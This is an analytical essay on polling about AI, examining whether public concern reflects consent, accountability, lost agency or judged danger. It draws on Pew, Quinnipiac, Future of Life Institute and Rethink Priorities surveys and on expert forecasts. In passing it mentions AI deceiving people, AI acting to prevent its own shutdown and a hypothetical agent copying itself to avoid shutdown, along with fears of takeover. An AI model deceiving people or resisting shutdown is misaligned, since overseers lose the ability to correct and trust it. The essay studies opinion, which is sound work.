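Sceptics can reply that almost anyone will ask for more control over almost anything, because they give up nothing by asking. Pew's question reduces this problem a little by letting people say they are comfortable with the control they have, and by randomising the order of the two options. The trend is also slight evidence against the objection, because the share who wanted more control rose from 55% in August 2024 to 61% ten months later, and a constant desire for control would not produce that rise. But the share who were unsure fell by five points over the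 same period, so much of the rise may have come from people making up their minds.

People can want more control over AI and still be willing to use it. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 73% of respondents in the same survey were willing to let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks. To answer the sceptics properly, a pollster would have to ask the same people about their control over other things, such as mobile phones or banks. If 61% wanted more control over those too, we would learn very little from Pew's figure about attitudes to AI in particular.

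AI is hardest to refuse at work. In a Rutgers survey in the summer of 2026, 31% of employed Americans said that their job required them to use AI. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the survey report, said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us". Workers don't necessarily resent such a requirement, since many jobs also require email. But a pollster could test the consent theory directly by comparing workers who must use AI with similar workers who chose to. If consent matters, those who must use it should be more worried.

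A member of a British citizens' council on biometrics (technology that recognises faces, fingerprints or voices) made the same comparison informally. Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), a review of 30 mostly British studies, quotes this juror, who thought it uncontroversial to use biometrics to get money out of the bank but a different matter "when other people can use it to identify you in the street", as the police might. The technology is much the same, but only the bank's customer chooses to use it. This is the clearest statement of the consent objection in the review, though it comes from one person, who may also have been thinking of what the police could do with the information.

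Pew tried something similar with imaginary situations, each put to half the sample. In most of them, people enjoy or benefit from something and later learn that AI was behind it. After learning this, 71% said they would think less of a political candidate whose speech they had liked, 45% would feel worse about a doctor's promising treatment, and 38% would like a song less. Danger can't easily explain why AI's role in a speech bothers far more people than its role in a medical treatment. Many may feel that the candidate deceived them, which is close to an objection about consent.

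Another of Pew's examples suggests that consent does not explain the concern. A loan applicant learns during the application that an AI program will make the decision, so she could still withdraw. But 57% said this would make them feel more negative about applying, compared with 41% who would feel worse about a helpful customer service chat after discovering that the representative was a chatbot. Being told in time did not make people comfortable, presumably because a loan matters more than a chat. To separate the effect of having a choice from the effect of the stakes, Pew would have to describe the same loan to two random groups and let only one of them choose a human decision-maker.

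The consent objection should be strongest over personal data, because companies trained many AI models on text and pictures whose owners never agreed to it. Pollsters mostly ask about the security of personal data. In February 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% that it would make it more secure. These answers don't measure concern about consent, because a company could keep data perfectly secure after taking it without permission.

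Answers to open-ended questions come a little closer to measuring concern about consent. The polling firm Civiqs asked people in 2025 how they thought AI was unsafe, and 7% mainly mentioned privacy or data security (*Public Perceptions of AI*, 2025). Some of them objected to companies using their old posts and photographs to train models. One complained that "everything you have ever posted online could be scraped". Others in the 7% worried about theft or being watched, so the share who objected to the lack of choice must be smaller.

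People can refuse to use chatbots, and some who worry about AI seem to do so. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) analysed two British government surveys from 2023 and 2024, with 9,172 respondents in total. It found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, at least weekly for personal purposes. The gap was especially wide among people who worried about AI's effects on society. Stephany and Duszynski suggest that avoiding the technology may be a reasonable response to real harms, including unclear rules about what happens to the information users type in. But avoiding chatbots does not stop an employer, a bank or the police from using AI on someone.

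### Who has to answer for harm

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Of all respondents, 45% had no trust at all, 29% had little, and only 3% had a lot.

They don't expect the government to make up for this. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. These answers concern institutional control, since someone who gives both has little confidence in either the companies that build AI or the government that regulates it.

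Questions about remedies are more useful than measures of distrust alone, which do not show what people would accept instead. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Under independent standards, a company could not simply vouch for itself. The question also mentions slower development, which makes agreement a little harder, though most respondents would not notice the delay.

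In the Rutgers survey, about three-quarters of Americans also said that organizations should disclose when they use AI to judge people: 76% said this of employers evaluating workers or applicants, 76% of companies making decisions about customers, and 77% of schools evaluating students. Fewer than 6% disagreed in any of these cases. Disclosure is necessary for both consent and accountability, since people can't refuse or appeal a decision they don't know AI was involved in. But because almost nobody disagreed, the question doesn't distinguish people with a serious objection from people who think a notice would do no harm.

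Rutgers also asked who should make decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical procedures. Fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. This fits the accountability theory, because people can complain to a human who signs the decision. But a responsible human is enough for only some people. While 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions and 26% with parole, between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, would not allow AI at all. About half of respondents, then, either want something more or don't believe the human would really be in charge.

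The Ada Lovelace Institute found similar wishes in Britain. People wanted independent regulation that "has 'teeth'", a way to appeal against decisions made by AI, and a meaningful say in matters that affect their daily lives. The institute was founded on the principle that legitimate decisions about AI must involve the people it affects, so it had reason to welcome this result. But its evidence includes nine studies in which members of the public had time to learn about and discuss the subject. Wishes that people still hold after doing so are probably firmer than quick answers to a poll.

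### Doing things for oneself

In June 2025, 51% of Americans told Pew they were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. Only 21% were as concerned that people would miss opportunities by being too reluctant to use it.

When Pew asked about particular abilities, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and 16% expected it to make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50% and 5%. People were less pessimistic about solving problems, with 38% expecting AI to make people worse at it and 29% better. A month later, Elon University surveyed 1,005 adults about AI's effect on people's "sense of individual agency" over the next ten years. In that survey, 49% expected the effect to be more negative than positive, and 11% expected the reverse.

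Other answers suggest that people want to keep some things human even where AI is unlikely to injure anyone. In Pew's survey, 73% said AI should play no role in religious advice, and 66% said the same about judging whether a couple could fall in love. Only 22% ruled it out for identifying suspects in a crime, where a mistake could put an innocent person in prison. People who considered only the possible harm probably wouldn't rank these uses in that order.

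Fears about agency support the view that people care about control over their own lives, but consent and accountability explain these fears less well. A student who lets a chatbot write her essays has consented to it, and no regulator can give her back the practice she missed. Consent does matter when other people's choices put pressure on her, for example if her classmates all use chatbots and she would fall behind without one.

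### What people mention without prompting

All of these questions asked people to react to a given idea, but Pew also asked an open question. In its June 2025 survey, 57% of adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, and Pew asked those in half of the sample for their main reason. It sorted the answers from 1,515 people into categories, sometimes putting one answer in several. Civiqs used AI to help sort 4,565 answers to its question about how AI is unsafe, had its staff check the results, and put each person in only one category.

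| Concern in people's own words | Pew, June 2025 | Civiqs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost abilities, dependence on AI | 27% | 11% |
| False or unreliable information | 18%, including fakes | 21%, plus 8% for deepfakes and impersonation |
| Control of AI | 17% | 12% lack of control and regulation, 8% AI becoming autonomous |
| Malicious use | 11% | 14% |
| Jobs | 9% | 9% |
| Privacy and data security | 3% | 7% |

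Pew's 17% for control combines the 9% who wrote about AI taking over with the 8% who wrote that there is no control over AI. Fears of a takeover concern control in the system sense, but an answer that nobody controls AI could refer to machines or to governments. Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* gives the example of a man in his sixties who wrote that "society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", which is the institutional sense. It would therefore be wrong to report that 17% of Americans fear rogue machines. The percentages also cover only the 57% of adults who rated the risks as high, so the 9% who wrote about a takeover are about 5% of all adults.

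Civiqs counted concerns about poor governance separately from concerns about machines escaping control. In its survey, 12% wrote about missing safeguards, weak oversight and companies that put profit first, while 8% wrote about superintelligent machines, often with a reference to *Terminator*.

Neither list has a category for consent, which is a problem for the view that consent is central to the concern. Even distrust of technology companies was the main reason for only 2% of the people who answered Pew, though three-quarters of Americans express it when Quinnipiac asks about company leaders. One explanation is that distrust is widespread but seldom the first thing people think of.

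Pew and Civiqs also asked questions that discourage answers about consent. Pew asked about risks to society, and someone who resents having no choice at work may not think of that as one. Civiqs asked what makes AI unsafe, but people can object to a system they consider safe. The choice of categories also affects the counts, since Civiqs put complaints about greedy companies under lack of control and regulation, whereas Pew had a separate category for distrust of technology companies. An open question such as "What, if anything, bothers you about the way AI has come into your life?" would make it easier for people to raise consent. Until a pollster asks it, the open answers support the claim that some people worry about governance and more worry about human abilities, but they offer little support for consent as a common complaint in its own right.

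People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Misuse also came up more often in open-ended answers, by 14% to 8% in the Civiqs survey and by 11% to 9% in Pew's.

This result fits the accountability theory, since a court can punish a human wrongdoer. But Quinnipiac did not specify which humans, so respondents may have pictured a scammer with a cloned voice, a government that spies on its citizens, or the head of an AI company. Worry about a crime such as scamming does not imply any objection to the way companies introduced AI.

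In the same poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival but only 33% chose autonomous agents, so at least 40% were concerned about survival without choosing autonomous agents. The choice therefore doesn't mean that most people are unconcerned about AI systems themselves.

### What predicts support for slowing or banning AI

If people object mainly to the institutions behind AI, those who distrust AI companies should support restricting it most strongly. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using a survey of 1,099 American adults from commercial online panels. The survey ran from May to July 2023, well before the political arguments of 2026.

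Each measure was the average of several answers on a scale from 1 to 7. For perceived risk, respondents rated how much they agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm them personally, people in the United States and future generations. For trust in companies, they rated their general trust and whether they believed AI's creators put safety over profits and can control what they build. The questions on support for slowing AI covered public campaigns and government regulation. Those on support for bans covered AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentient machines.

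The researchers then fitted an equation of this form, once for slowing AI and once for banning it:

support = b₀ + b₁ × trust in government + b₂ × trust in companies + b₃ × trust in AI + b₄ × perceived risk + background traits + error

The background traits included age, gender, education, politics and how often people came across AI. The researchers estimated both equations together because people who favour a slowdown more than predicted also tend to favour bans more than predicted. They did this with and without perceived risk in the equations. Each number in the table is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the trait on the left.

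| Predictor | Slowing AI, without risk | Slowing AI, with risk | Banning AI, without risk | Banning AI, with risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |
| Share of variation explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

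Perceived risk is by far the best predictor of support for slowing AI and for bans. Among people with the same background and the same levels of trust, those who see one standard deviation more risk are on average about 0.8 points more in favour of slowing AI and about 1.0 point more in favour of bans, on a seven-point scale. One standard deviation less trust in companies is associated with only about 0.2 points more support for slowing AI. Background traits alone explain 8% of the differences in support for slowing AI and 6% for bans.

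This seems to favour the view that people are judging the danger itself. But when the researchers added perceived risk to the analysis, the effect of trust in companies on support for a slowdown fell by about half, and its effect on support for bans disappeared. We would expect this if people who distrust companies see more danger in what those companies build and want restrictions for that reason. The Cumbrian farmers reasoned similarly. They could not measure caesium themselves, so their estimate of the danger depended on what they thought of the people who measured it.

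The reverse is just as possible, because someone who already thinks AI is dangerous has a good reason to distrust its makers. Bullock and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they could not establish which came first, and they say experiments are needed to find the causes. The question format may also explain some of the link, because people who tend to agree with any statement will agree both that AI is harmful and that governments should ban it. For all three questions about bans, agreeing meant supporting a ban, while one of the three about slowing AI was reversed. Consistent with this, perceived risk was the stronger predictor for bans.

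The model also doesn't measure consent. It compares the effects of trust and perceived risk, so we can't tell whether a right to refuse AI would have made these people less supportive of a ban.

### Distrust of AI companies, or of everyone

Perhaps Americans would express as little trust in the leaders of any large industry. The study by Bullock and colleagues somewhat supports this. Trust in governments, measured with a single question, had a correlation of 0.68 with trust in AI companies, so people who trusted one tended to trust the other. Nearly half of the variation in one kind of trust is shared with the other (0.68 squared is about 0.46).

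Yet in the model, among otherwise similar people, those who trust governments more are more in favour of restrictions, while those who trust companies more are less in favour of a slowdown. A general habit of distrust could not explain both results. The effect for governments is fragile, however. The main measure of trust in governments includes two questions about whether they have the power to regulate AI. When the researchers used only the direct question about trust, the coefficients fell to 0.08 for both slowing and banning AI. Much of the original effect may therefore reflect the belief that regulation is worth supporting if governments can enforce it.

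Party loyalty explains part of the distrust of government. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. Regulators' powers over AI did not change in a way that would explain these opposite shifts, so many people were probably judging the administration.

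Views of companies moved less. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in them fell from 60% to 53%, the share of Democrats rose from 59% to 65%, and the total stayed at 59%. Support for regulation also depends much less on party. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI in 2026, although the party with more confidence in AI to act in the public interest had changed since 2024.

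People in Britain also distinguish between institutions. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that they trust private industry less than other bodies to develop and regulate AI, so they do not distrust all institutions equally. This does not show whether people trust AI companies less than other companies. Quinnipiac could test that by asking the same respondents about the leaders of banks, drug makers and oil companies. If 74% had little or no trust in those leaders too, the figure for AI would mostly measure what Americans think of big business. That would not make their concern about AI unreasonable, because big businesses are building it.

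## Is the public judging the danger itself?

In the survey by Bullock and colleagues, the people who most wanted to slow or ban AI were those who thought it most dangerous. The simplest explanation is that they meant what they said. On this reading, people who tell a pollster that AI could escape human control have thought about it and find it plausible. They aren't confusing AI with a film or using the question to complain about big companies.

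One poll asked fairly directly about loss of control in the system sense. Android Central reported that 63% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become so advanced "that humans won't be able to control it anymore". But 61% thought it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", so at least 24% called both outcomes likely (63 + 61 − 100). Both could happen, since a program doesn't have to be smarter than people to be hard to stop. Some respondents may also have taken "somewhat likely" to mean merely possible, and others probably hadn't considered how their two answers fit together.

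Campaign groups have an interest in this reading, because a poll is a stronger argument for strict rules if respondents were judging the danger. The Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023), on the launch of AIPI, reports that 83% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and presents this as evidence that policymakers need to legislate. The word "could" makes this weak evidence, because people can agree that something could happen while thinking it very unlikely.

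### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) makes a similar argument from a more detailed survey. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a stated margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read descriptions of expert-level AI, which would pursue complex goals on its own and match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and superhuman AI, which would far surpass the best people at almost every mental task. Both descriptions mentioned that supporters expect benefits and critics warn of risks.

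In the survey, 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and about another 34% wanted developers to wait until they could show it was safe and controllable. The figures for expert-level AI were 17% and 40%. Only 5% wanted either kind as quickly as possible. When asked about general approaches, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. The institute concludes that the public has sent "a clear mandate" to policymakers and industry leaders to proceed cautiously.

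Some of these answers do look like judgements of danger. People were more cautious about the more powerful technology, but they weren't hostile to AI in general, since 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. CBS News found a similar mix a year later. Americans were optimistic about scientific advances and wanted companies to slow down but not stop.

But "mandate" is too strong a word. The 64% who oppose superhuman AI for now include people who would ban it forever and people who would welcome it once it was safe, and these two groups would want different laws. The Future of Life Institute's full results also show support for conflicting approaches. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both. In the whole sample, the three most popular approaches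 included regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software, although governments regulate medicines far more strictly than software.

Respondents also rated six reasons not to develop superhuman AI. The top two were human extinction and AI becoming impossible to control, and 66% called each a good reason. But 61% said the same of the lowest-rated reason, a transformation of human society and values. If people had weighed each danger separately, we would expect a bigger gap between extinction and a change in society and values.

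Two-thirds of respondents said that if companies developed advanced AI without proper safeguards, the chance of it doing significant harm to humanity would be 61% or more. Their answers don't show how likely they think such harm is overall, because the question leaves out how likely the safeguards are. Almost everyone would agree that cars without brakes would kill many people, even though nobody expects car makers to leave out the brakes.

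### Do better-informed people see more danger?

Bryson Gillette also asked 16 questions about what AI can already do and sorted respondents by score, which helps show whether those who know the most are still concerned.

| Opinion | High score (24% of sample) | Moderate (61%) | Low (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to | 77% | 66% | 52% |
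| Never develop superhuman AI, or wait until it is safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

This is the opposite of what Tully and colleagues found, since their low scorers were more fearful. The choice of questions probably explains the difference. In its quiz, Bryson Gillette asked whether AI can already deceive people and whether it can already act to prevent its own shutdown, and counted "yes" as correct. Fewer than half of respondents got each question right. Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous therefore scores points for that belief, so some of the link between knowledge and concern comes from the scoring. The institute could measure this effect by leaving out those two questions and sorting people again.

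Low scorers were also less likely to agree with almost every statement, including those about AI's benefits, which suggests that many were unsure or not paying much attention. People who called themselves advanced or expert, or who used AI often, gave answers closer to those of the low scorers. The quiz is decent evidence that people who know about AI's worst abilities tend to be more concerned, but it can't show whether the same is true of people who know more about AI in general.

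### Experts and the public on the same questions

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups more directly. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. To find the experts, it listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and emailed those who lived in the United States. The table also includes two figures on major harm from Pew's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*.

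| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64% | 39% |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| AI is unlikely to cause major harm to humans | 18% | 46% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 55% | 57% |
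| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 62% | 53% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |

The public and experts differ most on AI's benefits and least on who should be in control. About six in ten adults and 56% of experts also worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. This is evidence against attributing the public's wish for control and regulation to ignorance, since experts want the same things.

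The gap over personal benefit may not reflect a disagreement about AI, because a researcher who expects AI to help her career and a clerk who expects it to end his may both be right. The public was much gloomier than the experts about jobs in general, and TechRadar reports that the share of the public expecting fewer jobs has since risen to 71%. But the experts were gloomier about truck drivers. Most of them (62%) expected fewer truck-driving jobs, compared with 33% of the public, which puts them closer to the view of Ron Theusch, the Minnesota driver who feared self-driving trucks.

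People may worry more about jobs than about AI escaping control. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that when voters had to choose which worried them more, they leaned towards economic disruption.

The public was nearly twice as likely as the experts to expect major harm. But the experts' figure of 20% can't be taken as the view of AI experts in general. McClain and colleagues did not weight the expert sample, because nobody has reliable figures on who AI experts are, and the makeup of the sample affects the results. For example, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts thought AI would be good for the country. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts surveyed were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%.

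### Newer forecasts of catastrophe

"Major harm" could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction, but newer surveys define the harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents forecasts made between 19 May and 10 June 2026 by AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The experts forecast the worst outcomes for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans.

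For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. For AI researchers in particular, a 2023 survey is still the usual reference. The results of a 2024 survey in the same series are "coming soon", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

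| Survey | Event | Deadline | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow progress | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | Same | 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
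| 2023 survey of AI researchers | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | None | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |

The estimates range from 2% to 62% mainly because they cover very different events. An event that kills 50 people in 2040 would count in the first row, while the second row includes only events that kill more than 800 million. Saeri and colleagues found that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, but $100 billion in losses is enough to count as a catastrophe. They warn that their figures describe what experts believe and are not measured frequencies.

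Members of the public gave the smaller disaster a 35% chance of happening by 2050, while the experts gave it 62% and the superforecasters 70%. So the public does not exaggerate every AI risk, and may underestimate the risk of moderate disasters, such as cyberattacks and failures in power or water systems.

### How to read a stated probability

The public has given higher estimates of the risk of extinction than the researchers have. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults in June 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The respondents were volunteers from an online panel, and Rethink Priorities used a statistical model to estimate how all American adults would answer. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. An estimated 13% of adults would have answered exactly zero.

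All three figures can describe the same answers. Suppose ten people reply:

1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 50%, 90%

The most common answer, or mode, is 1%. The median is 15%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 10% and 20%. The mean is 26%, the total of 260 divided by ten, and the person who said 90% contributes nine of those 26 points. A campaigner could cite the mean to report that the average American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction, while a sceptic could cite the mode to report that the typical answer is one in a hundred.

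The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in a 1999 paper, *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, that people often write 50 when they have no idea. In everyday speech, "it's fifty-fifty" can mean "who knows?", so someone with no estimate may choose 50. If both people who said 50% in the example meant this, a pollster should leave them out. The remaining eight answers have a mean of 20% and a median of 6%, down from a median of 15% for all ten.

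The use of 50% to mean "don't know" affects other results too. Before the Harvard talk by Nate Soares, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, where a "don't know" would also fall. The Future of Life Institute's question about harm is less affected, because someone who answered 50% would not be among the two-thirds who said 61% or more. Pollsters can reduce the problem by offering "not sure" as an answer, or by asking anyone who says 50% whether they meant an even chance or had no idea.

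Public concern looks lower when polls offer verbal answers instead of numerical ones. In an April 2023 Rethink Priorities poll that used verbal answers, only 22% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% thought so for the next ten years. When people had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

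Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their real views. It asked them to guess how many Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely, because people who are embarrassed by a belief may still attribute it to others. The median guess was 13%, not far above the 9% who said so themselves. People who expected extinction were also more likely to support a pause in AI research. The answers are therefore probably sincere, but they may still be rough, because few people have practice estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

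### Agreeing with experts, and which experts

When the public and the experts agree, they may have different reasons. To find out whether ordinary people reason as experts do, a pollster would have to ask for their reasons or vary a relevant fact in the question, such as whether engineers can reliably shut a system down. The pollster could then see whether both groups revise their estimates.

Some people may have taken the experts' word for it. Landymore presents Politico's September 2026 poll as a sign that most Americans believe AI leaders who warn that their technology could destroy humanity. Relying on experts is sensible, but if that is where the concern comes from, a campaigner who cites both expert warnings and public opinion is counting the same evidence twice. AI leaders' warnings are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since so few Americans trust the people who run AI companies.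 University researchers, whom the Future of Life Institute's respondents trusted more, may have had more influence.

Experts also disagree too much for anyone to mark the public's answers right or wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 experts and forecasters with opposing views of AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If a member of the public said 5%, that would be far too low for the first group and far too high for the second. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3% ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability of disaster).

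Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Many of the AI experts surveyed were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. The experts divided roughly into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an agent that people may fail to control. Giving more weight to experts who know the safety arguments would partly decide the answer in advance, because people who find those arguments convincing are more likely to study them.

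Choosing among experts by their record of predictions would be fairer, but the available records cover only short-term questions. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed forecasts of AI's progress in 2025 made by people three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. That suggests they understand the technology, but someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists as an open question whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term existential risks.

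### Does concern follow events?

Even if nobody knows the true risk, we can ask how much the public's concern responds to evidence. The best test would be to interview the same people before and after a serious incident, such as an AI agent copying itself to avoid shutdown. If they are judging the danger, those who heard about the incident should become more worried about losing control of AI, while their views on AI art or cheating in schools should hardly change. A rise in all these worries would suggest that the news had only made them feel worse about AI in general.

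Concern should also sometimes fall, for example after engineers fix a dangerous fault or a predicted disaster fails to happen. And it should depend on how serious an incident was, not just on how much coverage it got. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read about either a minor or a major incident, in equally dramatic reports. If both reports caused the same alarm, people would be reacting to how dramatic the reports were.

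Rethink Priorities' polls in April and June 2023 come close to a before-and-after test of a warning, rather than an incident. Between the two polls, many prominent researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In June, 59% of adults agreed with the statement, but the share who worried about AI at least a fair amount in daily life barely changed, from 28% in April to about 32%. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50% would mean no difference. People seem to have accepted the warning without worrying much more, though the two polls questioned different people and many respondents may never have heard of the statement.

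The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could provide a better test. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the institute repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040. The panel includes both experts and members of the public, so the institute can compare how each group's answers changed over the same year of events. If they moved in the same direction and by similar amounts, that would be good evidence that ordinary people respond to what AI does. But regular surveys about AI probably make panel members follow the subject more closely than other people do.

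## How much do the answers depend on the question?

Comparing people's opinions before and after an event only makes sense if they already had an opinion before it. It is easy to pick an answer in a survey on a subject you never think about. If many people do this with questions about AI, pollsters are creating part of the concern they report.

### Answers made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for this suspicion in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, including whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

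Suppose that a share *s* of people have a firm opinion and always take the same side, while everyone else tosses a coin each time and so matches their earlier answer half the time. Then:

share on the same side twice = s + (1 − s)/2

This equals 13/20 only if *s* is 0.3. On this simple model, three people in ten had an opinion and the other seven answered without one.

Another political scientist, Christopher Achen, objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability. People with real opinions may understand a vague question differently each time they hear it, and so give different answers. This is a serious possibility with AI, since the term covers everything from film recommendations to robot soldiers.

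Some answers, though, can't reflect any earlier opinion. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of the people they questioned around Cincinnati gave an opinion on the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) warn that the subject of their own AI poll for Rethink Priorities was probably new to most respondents, and that some answers may be "pseudo-opinions" of this kind.

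Random guessing can't explain the most lopsided results, however. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which about 80% of registered voters favoured careful development of AI and 20% favoured rapid development. People who guess at random should split evenly between the two answers. Even if everyone who chose rapid development was guessing, only another 20% would have guessed the other way, which leaves at least 60% who really favoured care. When Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards, only 9% opposed them, so by the same reasoning at most 18% can have been guessing.

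This limit assumes that people without an opinion are equally likely to choose either side. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller, also a political scientist, explains why they may not be. He thinks that most people have conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer a pollster from the few that come to mind first. The news, the previous question or the wording can all influence which thoughts come first.

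A hypothetical respondent has ten thoughts about AI, six worrying and four hopeful. She recalls three at random and says she is concerned if at least two are worrying. That is true of 80 of the 120 possible sets of three, so there is a 67% chance she says she is concerned. If the interviewer first mentions rogue machines, which reminds her of one worrying thought, she recalls only the other two at random. She then says she is concerned unless both are hopeful, which is true of 6 of the 36 possible pairs, so the chance rises to 83%. In a poll of 1,000 people like her, mentioning rogue machines would lead about 167 more people to say they are concerned, even though nobody had learned anything new.

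On Zaller's account, her answer still partly reflects what she thinks. Someone with nine hopeful thoughts about AI and one worry would not call herself concerned in either version of the question. The pollster's wording matters most for people with mixed feelings, and there seem to be many of them. In June 2026, 37% of Americans told Pew they were equally concerned and excited about AI.

### How a question can push people

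A pollster can make one answer more likely by giving respondents a reason to choose it. *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for the American advocacy group Demand Progress, included a question on whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years. The question listed biological, chemical, radioactive and nuclear weapons, and blackmail as examples. 63% of respondents said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The examples bring frightening thoughts to mind, and the word "could" makes it hard to disagree.

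Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, especially if they are in a hurry or have no firm view. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found in the 1970s that a majority of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. When they put the reverse statement to a similar group, a majority agreed with that too. A pollster can reduce this bias by asking people to choose between two statements instead of asking whether they agree with one.

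This makes it hard to interpret polls that ask about several policies separately. In the survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), at least 37% of respondents must have supported both slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and an immediate pause (73 + 64 − 100). They may have wanted a pause first and strict rules afterwards, but some may just have approved of anything that sounded cautious.

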